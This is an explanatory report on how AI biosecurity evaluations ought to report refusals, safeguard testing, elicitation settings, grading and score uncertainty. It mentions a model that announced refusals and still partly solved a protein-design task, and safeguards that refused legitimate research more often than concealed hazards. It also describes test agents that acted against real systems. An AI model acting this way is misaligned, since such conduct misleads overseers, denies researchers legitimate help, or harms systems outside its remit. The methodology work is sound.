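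On 30 October, SecureBio could have accurately reported that GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused this task with its filters off. Two weeks later, the opposite was true. The product name and underlying checkpoint were the same both times, so a reader could not have used either to tell which finding applied. Evaluators need to report the variant and date with each finding.

A model report should keep the first finding even after the developer has fixed the problem, so that readers can see that the fix was recent and that SecureBio had only a week between receiving the updated configurations and delivering its final report. Readers might also be cautious about the 100% result, because OpenAI knew which task had exposed the weakness and SecureBio used the same task to check the fix. The result is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the reported problem, but weaker evidence about how the model would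 respond to other dangerous requests.

With refusals excluded, the four variants on SecureBio's virology chart scored between about 59% and 62%, which suggests that the safeguards had little effect on the knowledge SecureBio could measure. The same isn't true of every model, and where refusals are common, the decision to include or exclude them can determine the result.

### How refusals change a score

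In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model refuses 20, answers 56 correctly and gets 24 wrong. If the evaluators count refusals as failures, it scores 56%. If they exclude refusals, it scores 70% (56 of 80). With a rule-out threshold of 60%, they would clear the model under the first method but not the second.

Neither figure measures what the model could do if it answered every question. It might know the answers to none of the 20 refused questions or all of them, so its score on the full test could be anywhere from 56% to 76%. The 70% figure is a correct estimate of that score only if the model would do as well on the refused questions as on the others. There's little reason to expect that in a misuse evaluation, because models tend to refuse the most hazardous questions, which may be harder or easier than the rest.

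The problem grows with the number of refusals. In SecureBio's test on dangerous pathogens, the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing. Anthropic's Opus 4 scored higher on the questions it answered, but it refused over 90% of the test questions, so its score covers only the few that its safeguards allowed.

*BioSecBench-Function*, a LatchBio benchmark by Wang, Xu and colleagues, shows how much the choice can change a ranking. It tests whether AI agents can work out what a virus, bacterium or toxin does from experimental data. This would help scientists respond to an outbreak, but some of the tasks come from dual-use research, which could also help someone cause harm. The researchers ran each of the 111 tasks three times on 22 combinations of a model and a scaffold (the software that lets the model use tools and work in steps), for a total of 7,326 runs.

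| Model and scaffold | Runs refused | Score without refusals | Score with refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 with Claude Code | 17% | 50.3% (1st) | 42.3% (2nd) |
| Opus 4.8 with PI | 31% | 44.6% (3rd) | 31% (11th) |
| Grok 4.6 with Grok Build | 0.6% | 44.1% (4th) | 44.1% (1st) |

Anthropic's Opus 5 ranks first if refusals are excluded, and xAI's Grok 4.6 ranks first if they count as failures. Counting refusals as failures lowered scores by an average of 7 percentage points, but the drop ranged from 0 to 14, so no standard correction would have produced the right order.

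Wang and colleagues prefer to exclude refusals, because they want to measure ability without penalising a model for its safeguards. That is reasonable, but excluding refusals raises a model's score when it refuses questions it would have got wrong. On tasks about how easily a pathogen spreads, Opus 4.8 scored 100% with one scaffold and 58% with another when refusals were excluded. Most of the gap came from tasks that the model refused with the first scaffold but attempted and failed with the second. With refusals counted as failures, the scores were 38% and 36%.

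How to score refusals depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A scientist choosing a tool for the next outbreak should count refusals as failures, because the tool did not do the task. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability should not count them as failures, because an attacker may get past the refusal. Excluding refusals is better for that purpose, but it leaves the model's ability on the refused questions unmeasured, and only a test without safeguards can measure it.

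Evaluators should also report whether each refusal came from the model or from a block at the provider's API. In the BioSecBench-Function runs, all refusals recorded for Anthropic models and more than 97% of those for OpenAI and Google models were API blocks that occurred before the model had declined anything. The nine refusals recorded for Grok models all came from the models. Evaluators can learn almost nothing about a model from an API block, and a customer whose account is exempt from the filter might see completely different behaviour.

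It isn't always obvious what counts as a refusal. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task, offered a safer alternative, and then gave information that partly solved the original task. In one protein-design exercise, it stated a refusal in every run and still earned marks. An evaluator who searched for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have recorded every run as safe. SecureBio excluded these runs from its refusal-corrected scores, which keeps the method consistent but leaves out the help the model gave after refusing. Its report explained this, so readers could take it into account.

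The simplest solution is to publish the number of correct, incorrect and refused answers for each configuration, along with the rule for identifying a refusal. Readers can then calculate either score. McCaslin and colleagues already ask for the number of refused items when refusals affected the test, and adding the other two counts would take one line.

### GovAI's proposals for evaluating safeguards

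Refusal counts on dangerous questions can't show whether safeguards work well, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* measured refusals on 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and scaffold, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. LatchBio concluded that the safeguards reacted mostly to the wording of requests.

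That test shows why a report needs to state how often safeguards block harmless work. Its hazards were deliberately hard to spot, so it doesn't show that the same safeguards would miss an open request for a weapon.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations. The first two would make developers' results comparable. Developers would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks, break down the results by type of biological risk, and report how often the safeguards block harmless requests. They would also report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once the safeguards are bypassed.

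SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* already provides a suitable benchmark, which scores models both on refusing dangerous biology questions and on answering safe ones. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found that the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best models, and answered 99% of the safe ones. Together, the two scores show that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards were too permissive, whereas the score on safe prompts alone would have made them look excellent.

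Refusal rates broken down by type of risk will be harder to get. Wang and colleagues withheld their breakdown from the public and offered it to qualified partners, which they describe as common biosecurity practice. Refusal rates for each kind of pathogen could show an attacker where the safeguards are weakest. GovAI's recommendation may therefore work best if developers publish the overall rates and give the breakdown to reviewers they trust.

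GovAI's third recommendation is to report whether the safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration instead of once per model, because a company may offer one model with different protections on different platforms and access tiers. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a statement about the production configurations would not cover a trusted customer who used the model without filters.

Under the fourth recommendation, developers would specify how safeguards must get stronger as a model gives more biological help, even if it stays within the same capability tier. Tiers are broad, so without this requirement a developer could keep the same protections while its models moved from the bottom of a tier to near the top. Under the fifth, developers would report how they reassess safeguards when new findings emerge, which would cover episodes such as OpenAI's response to SecureBio's October findings.

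The last two would protect legitimate science. GovAI wants developers to create trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers and to add oversight wherever they relax a model's restrictions. An evaluation of such a programme would have to cover the vetting and the oversight as well as the model's answers.

GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly test safeguards in the model itself and omit others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines a framework for assessing them all and suggests combining the results into overall "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. These levels would be convenient for regulators but could hide a weakness like the one in GPT-6.2 Astra's first variant, where one layer had almost stopped working while the product as a whole still refused everything.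 Developers that adopt the levels should also publish the result for each layer.

### Reporting the effort to defeat safeguards

The credibility of a claim that safeguards held up depends on how hard evaluators tried to defeat them. At a minimum, McCaslin and colleagues want a report to state whether the evaluators tried at all. For full credit, it must also describe how rigorous the attempts were, for example in time spent, or explain why there were none. Their invented sample report lists 240 person-hours over six weeks, plus 12 more for one test on which the model often refused. The public report can omit the methods if the developer shares them with at least one outside body, such as a government safety institute.

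SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 shows how to report a modest testing effort honestly. Three experts with doctorates spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with pre-release versions of the model and found that these versions refused fairly reliably. But SecureBio said that it had not focused on breaking the safeguards or tested their robustness systematically, so it was unsure whether a highly motivated user could get around them.

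Hours are an imperfect measure, because a specialist may find a weakness in an afternoon that a beginner would miss in a month. The report should also state the testers' experience, how much they knew about the safeguards, whether they succeeded, and which configuration they tested. For example, if a developer replaced its filters in the fifth week of a six-week exercise, the testers spent most of those 240 hours on filters that the developer never released.

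## Recording how the model was run

Elicitation is evaluators' effort to draw out a model's best performance in a test. The same model can score very differently depending on how evaluators phrase the questions, how long they let it work, what software they connect it to and which attempts they count. For example, evaluators have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the same general-knowledge benchmark. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, attribute the gap to the different software that ran the test.

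Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless, and readers can judge that risk only if the report lists the settings.

### What each setting does

The prompt is the text that evaluators give the model, including any instructions about its role or the format of its answer. In STREAM's invented sample, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in one run with a more academic prompt. For full credit, STREAM asks that a report explain how the evaluators designed their prompts and, if possible, include examples.

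Comparing two models on the same prompt can be unfair, because the wording may work poorly for one of them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends marking every model's answers in the same way, but says the purpose of the test should determine how strictly to standardise the prompts. The report should state whether the prompts differed between models.

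Sampling temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At zero, the model picks the most likely next word, so repeated attempts tend to be nearly identical, though they can differ slightly because of, for instance, how a provider groups requests for processing. Higher temperatures produce more varied attempts, which helps if only one has to succeed. The report should give the temperature and any limits on which words the model could choose from (top-p and top-k).

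Reasoning effort sets how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers name their own levels, so one company's "high" may not match another's. A report should therefore give both the level's name and any cap on reasoning tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks for UK AISI. Its main experiment used "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's, with a cap of 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call.

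Evaluators limit attempts by turns, tokens or time, and the different units make the limits hard to compare. McFadyen and colleagues converted one benchmark's usual limit of 250 turns into about 16 million tokens, and another's limit of 3.3 hours into about 7.3 million. A report should say whether its limit covers a single call or the whole attempt, and whether it counts the text the model reads as well as what it writes. It should also say how many attempts reached the limit, because the model might have succeeded with a higher one. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens an agent needs for software and cyber tasks rise with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed limit ends attempts at the longest tasks first.

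The report should list the tools the model could use, such as web search, code execution or a scientific database, and describe the environment in which it used them, especially any internet access. A model without internet access may lack something that every attacker has, but one with access may look up the benchmark's answers or do real damage. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes cyber tests in which the institute gave agents internet access to mirror an attacker's tools. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real systems. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access. The report should give the date of any such change, because scores from before and after it may not be comparable.

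The same scaffold can improve one model's results and worsen another's. Batzner and colleagues collected results on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark in which switching from the CORE-Agent scaffold to Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Anthropic's Opus and lowered that of another. A report can simply name an open-source scaffold and its version, but it needs to describe a private one.

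Evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model for a test, which means training it further on similar tasks. This changes the weights, so the report should treat the result as a separate model version. McCaslin and colleagues want a description of the training data, since "custom fine-tuning" alone could mean training on a few dozen examples or on a large expert-written collection.

Evaluators usually choose these settings by trial and error. If they use the final test questions to do it, they may end up with a prompt that happens to suit those questions and a score that overstates the model's general ability. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the test for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

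This advice is hard to follow with a small benchmark. A 100-question test would leave only 20 to 30 questions for the final score, making the result imprecise. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of tuning questions usually matters more than their share. An evaluator who can't spare any questions should disclose that they used the same ones for tuning and for the final score. That score is probably too high, which is a less serious problem when the evaluator wants to show that a model lacks a capability than when they want to show that it has one.

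### Average success and success in at least one attempt

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a task in one attempt, and it makes k attempts. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which evaluators call pass@k. With a 10% chance per attempt, pass@k is about 41% over five attempts and 88% over twenty.

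The formula applies to a single task and can be badly wrong when applied to an average over many tasks. An average of 10% could come from a model that always solves 10 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 90. Its score for at least one success in five attempts would still be 10%. A model that solves half the tasks 20% of the time and never solves the rest also averages 10%, but its score would be 34%.

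Evaluators should therefore count successes for each task. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaging this chance over all the tasks gives an estimate that doesn't depend on the tasks being equally hard.

Separate attempts at one task are close to independent if the model starts afresh each time and nothing carries over. But an agent might find useful files from its last attempt, or a provider might block the account after the first suspicious request, making every later attempt fail. A model that can see its previous answers may learn from its mistakes or get stuck repeating them. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions within one attempt, but ended the attempt if at least three in a row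 had the same meaning.

An attacker benefits from repeated attempts only if they can recognise the successful one. Someone breaking into a computer usually knows when an attempt has worked. But a novice with five laboratory protocols, only one of them correct, might have to try each one, which would take weeks and use up materials.

The report must state how the evaluators scored repeated attempts at a task. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each of five independent attempts, its expected score is 41% if any success counts, 10% if the evaluators pick one answer at random, and under 1% if at least three answers must be correct.

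In STREAM's sample text, a fictional developer generates five answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one. This is a poor example because finding that answer requires an answer key, which an attacker doesn't have. To represent an attacker who can't check answers, evaluators could have the tested model or a second model choose an answer without seeing the key.

McFadyen and colleagues checked how much this matters. Their main results credited a model if any of its submissions was correct, even when it had no way to identify the correct one. When they counted only the first or last submission in those runs, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest fall was on HealthBench, a medical benchmark on which models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some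 benchmarks, so even an attacker without expertise might get some of the benefit of repeated attempts.

### Ablations

An ablation repeats a test with one condition changed, to show how much that condition affects the score. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks in two conditions, with the same scaffold and token limits in both. In one, they told the model after each submission whether it was correct (or, on HealthBench, gave it a partial score). In the other, they told it only that they had saved its answer.

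The difference was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. Allowing repeated submissions added 9.3 percentage points without feedback and 25.2 points with it. The reported ratios imply that the models started at about 24% in both conditions, then reached about 33% without feedback and 50% with it. A rule-out threshold of 40% would have cleared the average model only in the condition without feedback.

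Feedback made a smaller but still significant difference on one software benchmark and no significant difference to eventual success on the other three. The effect of the token limit also varied. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, although that test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens on HealthBench added 0.3 points. Evaluators therefore need to run ablations on their own test, since they can't safely apply a correction measured on another.

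McCaslin and colleagues require a report to give results for major, safety-relevant variations in the test conditions or to state that the evaluators tried none. This makes it harder for a developer to publish only the results from the most reassuring condition. But if evaluators change several conditions at once, readers may not be able to tell how much each change affected the score. In the paper's invented example, a score rises from 47.3% to 63.7%. Extra scaffolding alone adds about 5 points, while the other 11 come from the combined effect of a higher resource limit and taking the best of five attempts.

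For token limits, it is better to test a range than a single alternative. Evaluators can then plot the score against the number of tokens used and see whether it was still rising when they stopped. McFadyen and colleagues estimate the final slope from the last doubling of the limit:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens, and a slope below 1 is treated as weak growth. In an invented example, a model scores 58.0% with 5 million tokens and 58.6% with 10 million. This small gain of 0.6 points comes from only doubling the tokens, so the slope is about 2. If that growth continued, the model would reach a 60% rule-out threshold at about 50 million tokens, so the report should describe 58.6% as a lower bound.

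The range also matters when comparing models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained more from large limits, so a test with a small limit can understate how much a new model has improved on the last.

### What a reusable run record contains

Evaluators often leave these settings out. Batzner and colleagues collected more than 200,000 results in 31 reporting formats. On average across the formats, only 23% of results included the temperature or the maximum number of tokens, and only 27% included the platform that served the model. When the researchers counted every result equally, 98% lacked a known platform.

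The proposed remedy is a machine-readable record, a structured file that software can check and compare with others. The EvalEval Coalition, a community of evaluation researchers, runs the project. In September, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) presented the coalition's work with UK AISI. The format works with software that many evaluators already use, including UK AISI's open-source Inspect AI. A converter turns Inspect AI's logs into records automatically.

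Each record has four main parts and an optional fifth for individual questions. The table fills them in for Heron 3, the invented model from the previous section, and adds details that a misuse evaluation needs.

| Part of the record | Invented entry for Heron 3 |
|---|---|
| Source | The developer's biosecurity team; final run on 14 April 2026, after tuning on separate questions |
| Model and access | Checkpoint 0412, through the developer's API; filters off, refusal training present |
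| Configuration | Temperature 1.0; top-p unknown; high reasoning effort; 10 million tokens per attempt, including input, output and reasoning; code execution but no internet; scaffold version 2.3; exact version of the evaluation code |
| Results | 100 questions, five separate attempts at each; 58% average success; 71% with at least one success in five; higher scores mean greater capability |
| Individual questions | Prompts and answers withheld from the public; full logs available to a government institute |

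The results entry shows why a threshold needs to specify how to combine attempts. With a rule-out threshold of 60%, Heron 3 would pass if the threshold applied to its average success rate, but fail if it applied to its rate of success in at least one of five attempts.

When a setting such as top-p is unknown, it is useful to say so. Batzner and colleagues record missing settings as missing, because software that silently filled in a default could make two different tests look identical. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that allowing blank fields keeps valuable but incomplete results in the collection. This is sensible for an archive of old results, but a developer writing a new model report has less excuse for blanks, because it chose the settings or can ask whoever did.

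Even a sparse record can be useful. One entry in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* reports that an outside organisation, Arcadia Impact, tested the model grok-2-1212 on the GAIA benchmark and measured an accuracy of about 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. The entry also lists the Inspect AI version, 0.3.87, so anyone who gets a different score can check whether the software has changed.

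Logs of individual answers can show errors that don't appear in average scores. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results with official records. On one reasoning benchmark, the Pythia model's official answers were blank and all scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. On another, the two runs used different questions even though they followed the same procedure. In a misuse evaluation, blank answers could look like evidence that a model is safe.

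For agents, the log should include the full transcript of messages, tool calls and tool responses. UK AISI's *Transect* (2026) notes that a final score reveals little about which approaches an agent tried or where it got stuck. A transcript might show, for example, that an agent failed because a program it needed wasn't installed. The evaluators could then install it and repeat the test before drawing conclusions about the model.

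### How much elicitation is enough

Evaluators disagree about whether to aim for the best performance anyone could get from a model or the performance the actor in the threat model could get. McCaslin and colleagues lean towards the first view, because only the best available methods reveal the upper end of a model's abilities. They also want readers to be able to check that the methods fit a realistic actor. Under the international network's looser definition, evaluators should draw out abilities to the level their objective requires, which may be below the maximum.

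The main argument for putting a lot of effort into drawing out a model's abilities is that the methods for doing so improve after its release, as UK AISI warned in 2024. Computation also gets cheaper, so a small group may later be able to afford a method that only a government can afford this year.

On the other hand, maximum elicitation effort can overstate what a particular actor could do. STREAM's fictional developer has six full-time researchers working on elicitation for eight weeks, with help from outside specialists. STREAM's fictional novices could not match that. If the developer restricted its model because of a score that only such a team could obtain, legitimate users would lose access with little benefit to safety.

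Money may limit the novices less than it seems. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, a 10-million-token attempt costs $50, so their $15,000 would buy 300 attempts at the one task they care about. They would have more trouble building a good scaffold and recognising a correct answer. An evaluator who wants to represent them should therefore allow plenty of tokens and attempts but use ordinary tools and no answer key.

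The evaluator has to run every task, and so pays more than the attacker. At the same price, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $25,000 for one model in one condition. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces a tool that cuts this cost by ending runs once the estimates are precise or stable enough. An evaluator who uses such a tool should report the stopping rule, because the number of attempts will differ between tasks.

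The claim being made should determine which of the two standards evaluators use. They need the strongest elicitation they can manage to rule out a capability, but conditions that novices could reproduce to claim that novices could use it. McFadyen and colleagues see value in both high and low budgets, because high budgets show what well-resourced actors could achieve and low ones show what is accessible to everyone else.

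Even the strongest elicitation finds only the best performance one team could obtain in the time available, so a report that calls its result the model's "maximum capability" claims too much. The report should give the hours spent, the methods tried and abandoned, and whether the score was still improving when the team stopped.

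## Reporting benchmark scores, comparisons and uncertainty

Two evaluators can run the same model with identical settings and get very different scores if one of them wrote harder questions or marked answers more strictly. The report therefore has to describe the test in as much detail as the model settings.

### What the test contained

The number of questions limits how precise a score can be. McCaslin and colleagues want a report to state how many questions the evaluators used. If the evaluators used only part of a longer test, they should also give the full number and explain how they chose the part. Using only the hardest questions lowers every model's score, so some models would wrongly fall below a rule-out threshold set on the full test. Keeping only the questions most relevant to the threat model can improve a test, but the evaluators then need a new baseline on those questions.

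The answer format changes what a score means. Guessing earns about 25% on questions with four options and one right answer. Some of SecureBio's questions require the model to select every correct statement. With five statements there are 31 possible selections, so a guess succeeds about 3% of the time. Models can also use clues in the wording of the options. SecureBio updated its virology test to resist such shortcuts, and the first GPT-6.2 Astra variant scored about 61% on both the old and new versions. This is good evidence that the model's high score didn't depend on the shortcuts SecureBio removed.

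*Five things (July 2, 2026)* (2026) reports that RAND researchers asked seven AI agents to name the right computational biology tool for a stated function, and many scored around 80%. Every agent was less accurate when the researchers put the same question inside a realistic biological workflow. Reporting only the 80% figure would overstate how well the agents could choose tools in practice.

Readers also need to know who wrote the answer key and who checked it. *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* explains that OpenAI built a data-analysis benchmark of 129 questions and sent 82 of them to outside experts. OpenAI also tested whether plausible but incorrect analyses would fail. Reporting both question counts lets readers see that the outside review covered about two-thirds of the benchmark.

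If 10% of the answers in a benchmark's answer key are wrong, a perfect model gets about 90%, and evaluators might mistake the missing 10 points for a gap in its knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues cite several biology benchmarks on which scores levelled off well below 100%, possibly for this reason. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) adapts methods from educational testing to find faulty questions, using statistics on how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. An expert should recheck any question that the best models miss more often than the worst ones. If the evaluators then drop the question, they should say whether they had already seen the tested model's answer to it.

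A sample question shows readers more than a paragraph of description, if the question is typical. In STREAM's invented example, the developer blanks out the pathogen, the genes and the laboratory steps, but keeps the question's structure and the approximate length of the missing passages. The developer also reports that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can see how much detail the test demands without learning anything dangerous.

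### Grading by experts

An answer key is enough to score a multiple-choice test, but someone has to judge a written laboratory protocol. The report should state how many graders there were, their qualifications, employers and training, and the instructions they followed. Microbiologists and general biologists might grade the same protocol differently, because only the microbiologists would notice a missing step that ruins the experiment.

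Blinding means that graders don't know whether a person or a model wrote an answer. Without it, a grader who expects models to make things up may mark their answers more harshly. Blinding is hard when models have a recognisable style, so evaluators could ask the graders afterwards to guess who wrote each answer, and report how often the graders were right.

The report should also explain how the graders settled disagreements. In STREAM's fictional example, the graders disagreed on 23% of questions, discussed them, and excluded 7% of the responses because they still couldn't agree. Excluding responses can change the score. If a model got 26 of 48 questions right and the graders dropped three, its score could be from 51% to 58%, depending on which three.

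Raw agreement between graders can mislead, because two people who mark at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. Suppose two graders mark the same 100 answers:

| | Grader B: correct | Grader B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A: correct | 50 | 10 |
| Grader A: wrong | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 80 answers, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Each grader marked 60% of the answers correct. If they had done so independently, they would both have said "correct" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both "wrong" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), for a chance agreement of 0.52. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

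κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

The correction matters most on hard tests, where most answers are wrong. Suppose instead that both graders rejected 80 answers, and that each accepted 10 that the other rejected. They still agree 80% of the time, but chance agreement is now 0.82 and kappa is about −0.11. They never agree that an answer is correct, which is the judgement that matters in a misuse evaluation.

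Cohen's kappa works for two graders. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, can also be used with more graders and with missing marks. Evaluators should calculate either one from the marks the graders gave before any discussion, since the discussion is meant to make them agree.

### Grading by another model

Expert time is expensive, so evaluators often have a second AI model mark the answers. The report should name that model, describe any extra training and include its instructions. McCaslin and colleagues warn that automated graders may favour answers from their own model family, which is a problem when a developer uses one of its models to mark another. Taking the median of several marks, as STREAM's fictional developer does, reduces random error but does not reduce this kind of bias.

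Evaluators can check an automated grader by having experts mark a sample of the same answers. STREAM's fictional developer does this for 192 of 1,920 answers and reports a Spearman correlation of about 0.8. A Spearman correlation measures only whether the two sets of marks rank the answers similarly. A grader that gave every answer 10 points too many would still get a correlation of 1 and would turn a true score of 54% into 64%. A grader that gave 10 points too few could make a dangerous model appear safe. STREAM gives full credit for reporting the correlation, but evaluators should also report the average difference between the automated and expert marks.

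Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, used a model to grade stepwise laboratory instructions and concluded that the grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study. One difficulty was the rubrics, including how they should treat the order of steps. An automated grader that compares answers with a reference answer may also fail a sound but unconventional protocol, so experts should check some of the answers it failed.

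### Human baselines

Evaluators who report that a model "outperformed experts" should explain who the experts were. In STREAM's invented baseline, 15 people with doctorates average 62%. Only two of them are virologists, so on a virology test that average would mostly reflect the scores of people working outside their field. The average also leaves out differences between topics, such as the microbiologists' scores of 71.2% on pathogen modification and 58.3% on delivery mechanisms. A well-funded team could consult a different specialist on each topic, so for that threat, the best group's score on each topic would be a fairer comparison than the overall average.

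The way experts are recruited can bias a baseline. The fictional developer found its experts through an existing network, through referrals from that network and by contacting authors directly. It admits that 13 of the 15 were based in the US and that few had direct experience of weapons development.

Human experts also need the right conditions to perform at their best. If they are rushed, bored or cut off from their usual tools, they do badly and the model looks more dangerous than it is. STREAM asks evaluators to report the time allowed, the time people actually spent, the tools they could use, and how they were motivated. The experts in its fictional example had eight hours, internet access without AI assistants, and $200 an hour. The largest listed bonus for a high score was $200, which is small next to about $1,600 in basic pay. That may not be enough to make an expert check an answer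 twice, although 14 of the 15 rated their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher.

People and models should answer the same questions wherever possible, but evaluators sometimes give people a shorter test or only questions in their own field. Refusals can also create a mismatch. SecureBio excludes them from its virology scores, so a model that refuses many questions is scored on a different set from the experts. Evaluators could recalculate the experts' score on the questions the model answered and publish it alongside the original.

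A difference between two scores can be ambiguous when it is given as a percentage. UK AISI reported that models exceed its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions "by up to 60%". If experts scored 40%, a model that did 60% better would score 64%, while a model that did 60 percentage points better would score 100%. Reporting both the model's score and the experts' score avoids this ambiguity.

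### When there is no human baseline

Human baselines are sometimes impractical to collect. STREAM's fictional developer explains that export-control law would have limited whom it could recruit and required approvals taking 6 to 12 months. In other cases a human baseline adds little because earlier models already did far better than any expert. A report that omits the baseline should give the reason and support it, for example with an estimate of the cost.

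It then needs another way to interpret the score. A developer whose model is well behind the leaders can compare it with a stronger model, as long as readers know what that stronger model can do. Another option is a Delphi process, in which experts give their judgements separately, see a summary of the group's views and revise their own over several rounds. The fictional panel that called scores of 45–65% moderately concerning had eight members and took three rounds. It treated anything above 65% as highly concerning. A panel should set its bands before it sees the model's score, for the same reason that developers should pre-register thresholds.

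Expert judgement is becoming harder to rely on. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* points out that benchmarks consist of expert knowledge that some scientists write down and others check. If a model knows more than both groups, they may mark a correct answer wrong, and nobody on the project would notice. Tests with a measurable outcome, such as whether a program runs or a prediction matches an unpublished experiment, are less exposed to this problem.

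### How precise is the score?

A model that answers 26 of 48 questions correctly scores 54%. This is below a rule-out threshold of 60%, but the score alone does not show that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

But the 48 questions are only a sample of those the evaluators could have asked. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter on measurement in AI, makes the general point that almost nobody cares about the particular questions on a benchmark. People report the score because they expect it to hold more widely. The standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary from one set of questions to another:

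standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion correct and n is the number of questions. For 26 correct answers out of 48, this is √(0.54 × 0.46/48), or about 7.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which gives roughly 40% to 68%. If evaluators repeated the whole procedure many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true score on that kind of question.

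The interval includes the 60% threshold, so the result does not establish that the model is below it. The interval also spans all three of the fictional Delphi panel's bands, from below 45% to above 65%. For the whole interval to fall below 60%, the model would have to answer 22 or fewer of the 48 questions correctly, or score 54% on a test of about 280 questions.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

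- Each question is simply right or wrong and counts equally. If answers can earn partial credit, evaluators should use the spread of the question scores instead.
- The questions resemble a random sample of the kind the evaluators care about. No formula can correct for a test that leaves out an important technique.
- The result on one question doesn't help to predict the result on another, once the overall score is known.
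- The score isn't too close to 0% or 100%. For 48 out of 48 the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is plainly wrong. A rough rule for perfect scores, 3/n, puts the lower limit at about 94%.

Misuse tests often violate the assumption of independence because experts write several questions about the same experiment. Suppose the 48 questions come in 12 groups of four, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large. The test is about as informative as 19 independent questions, and the interval widens to roughly 32% to 76%.

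*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory test from November 2026 of whether a model can predict experimental results. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, which protects well against the model having seen the answers in training. But 21 right-or-wrong questions would give an interval of about 21 percentage points either side of a score near 50%, even if the questions were independent, and results from the same academic may well be related.

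### Why rerunning the same questions isn't enough

An evaluator with an inconclusive result will probably want to rerun the test. Suppose the model takes the same 48 questions ten times and gets 260 of its 480 answers right. Putting n = 480 into the formula narrows the interval to about 50–59%, so the model now appears below the threshold.

This is a mistake, because the evaluators still have only 48 questions. If the model gave the same answers every time, the other nine runs would have added no information at all. Reruns reduce the uncertainty caused by the model's own randomness. They can't show how it would have done on different questions. The uncertainty in the average score has two parts:

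variance of the score = (variation between questions)/n + (variation between runs)/(n × k)

Here k is the number of runs. Increasing k shrinks only the right-hand term, while adding questions shrinks both terms. The practical solution is to average the model's results on each question, then calculate the standard error from the spread of those 48 averages.

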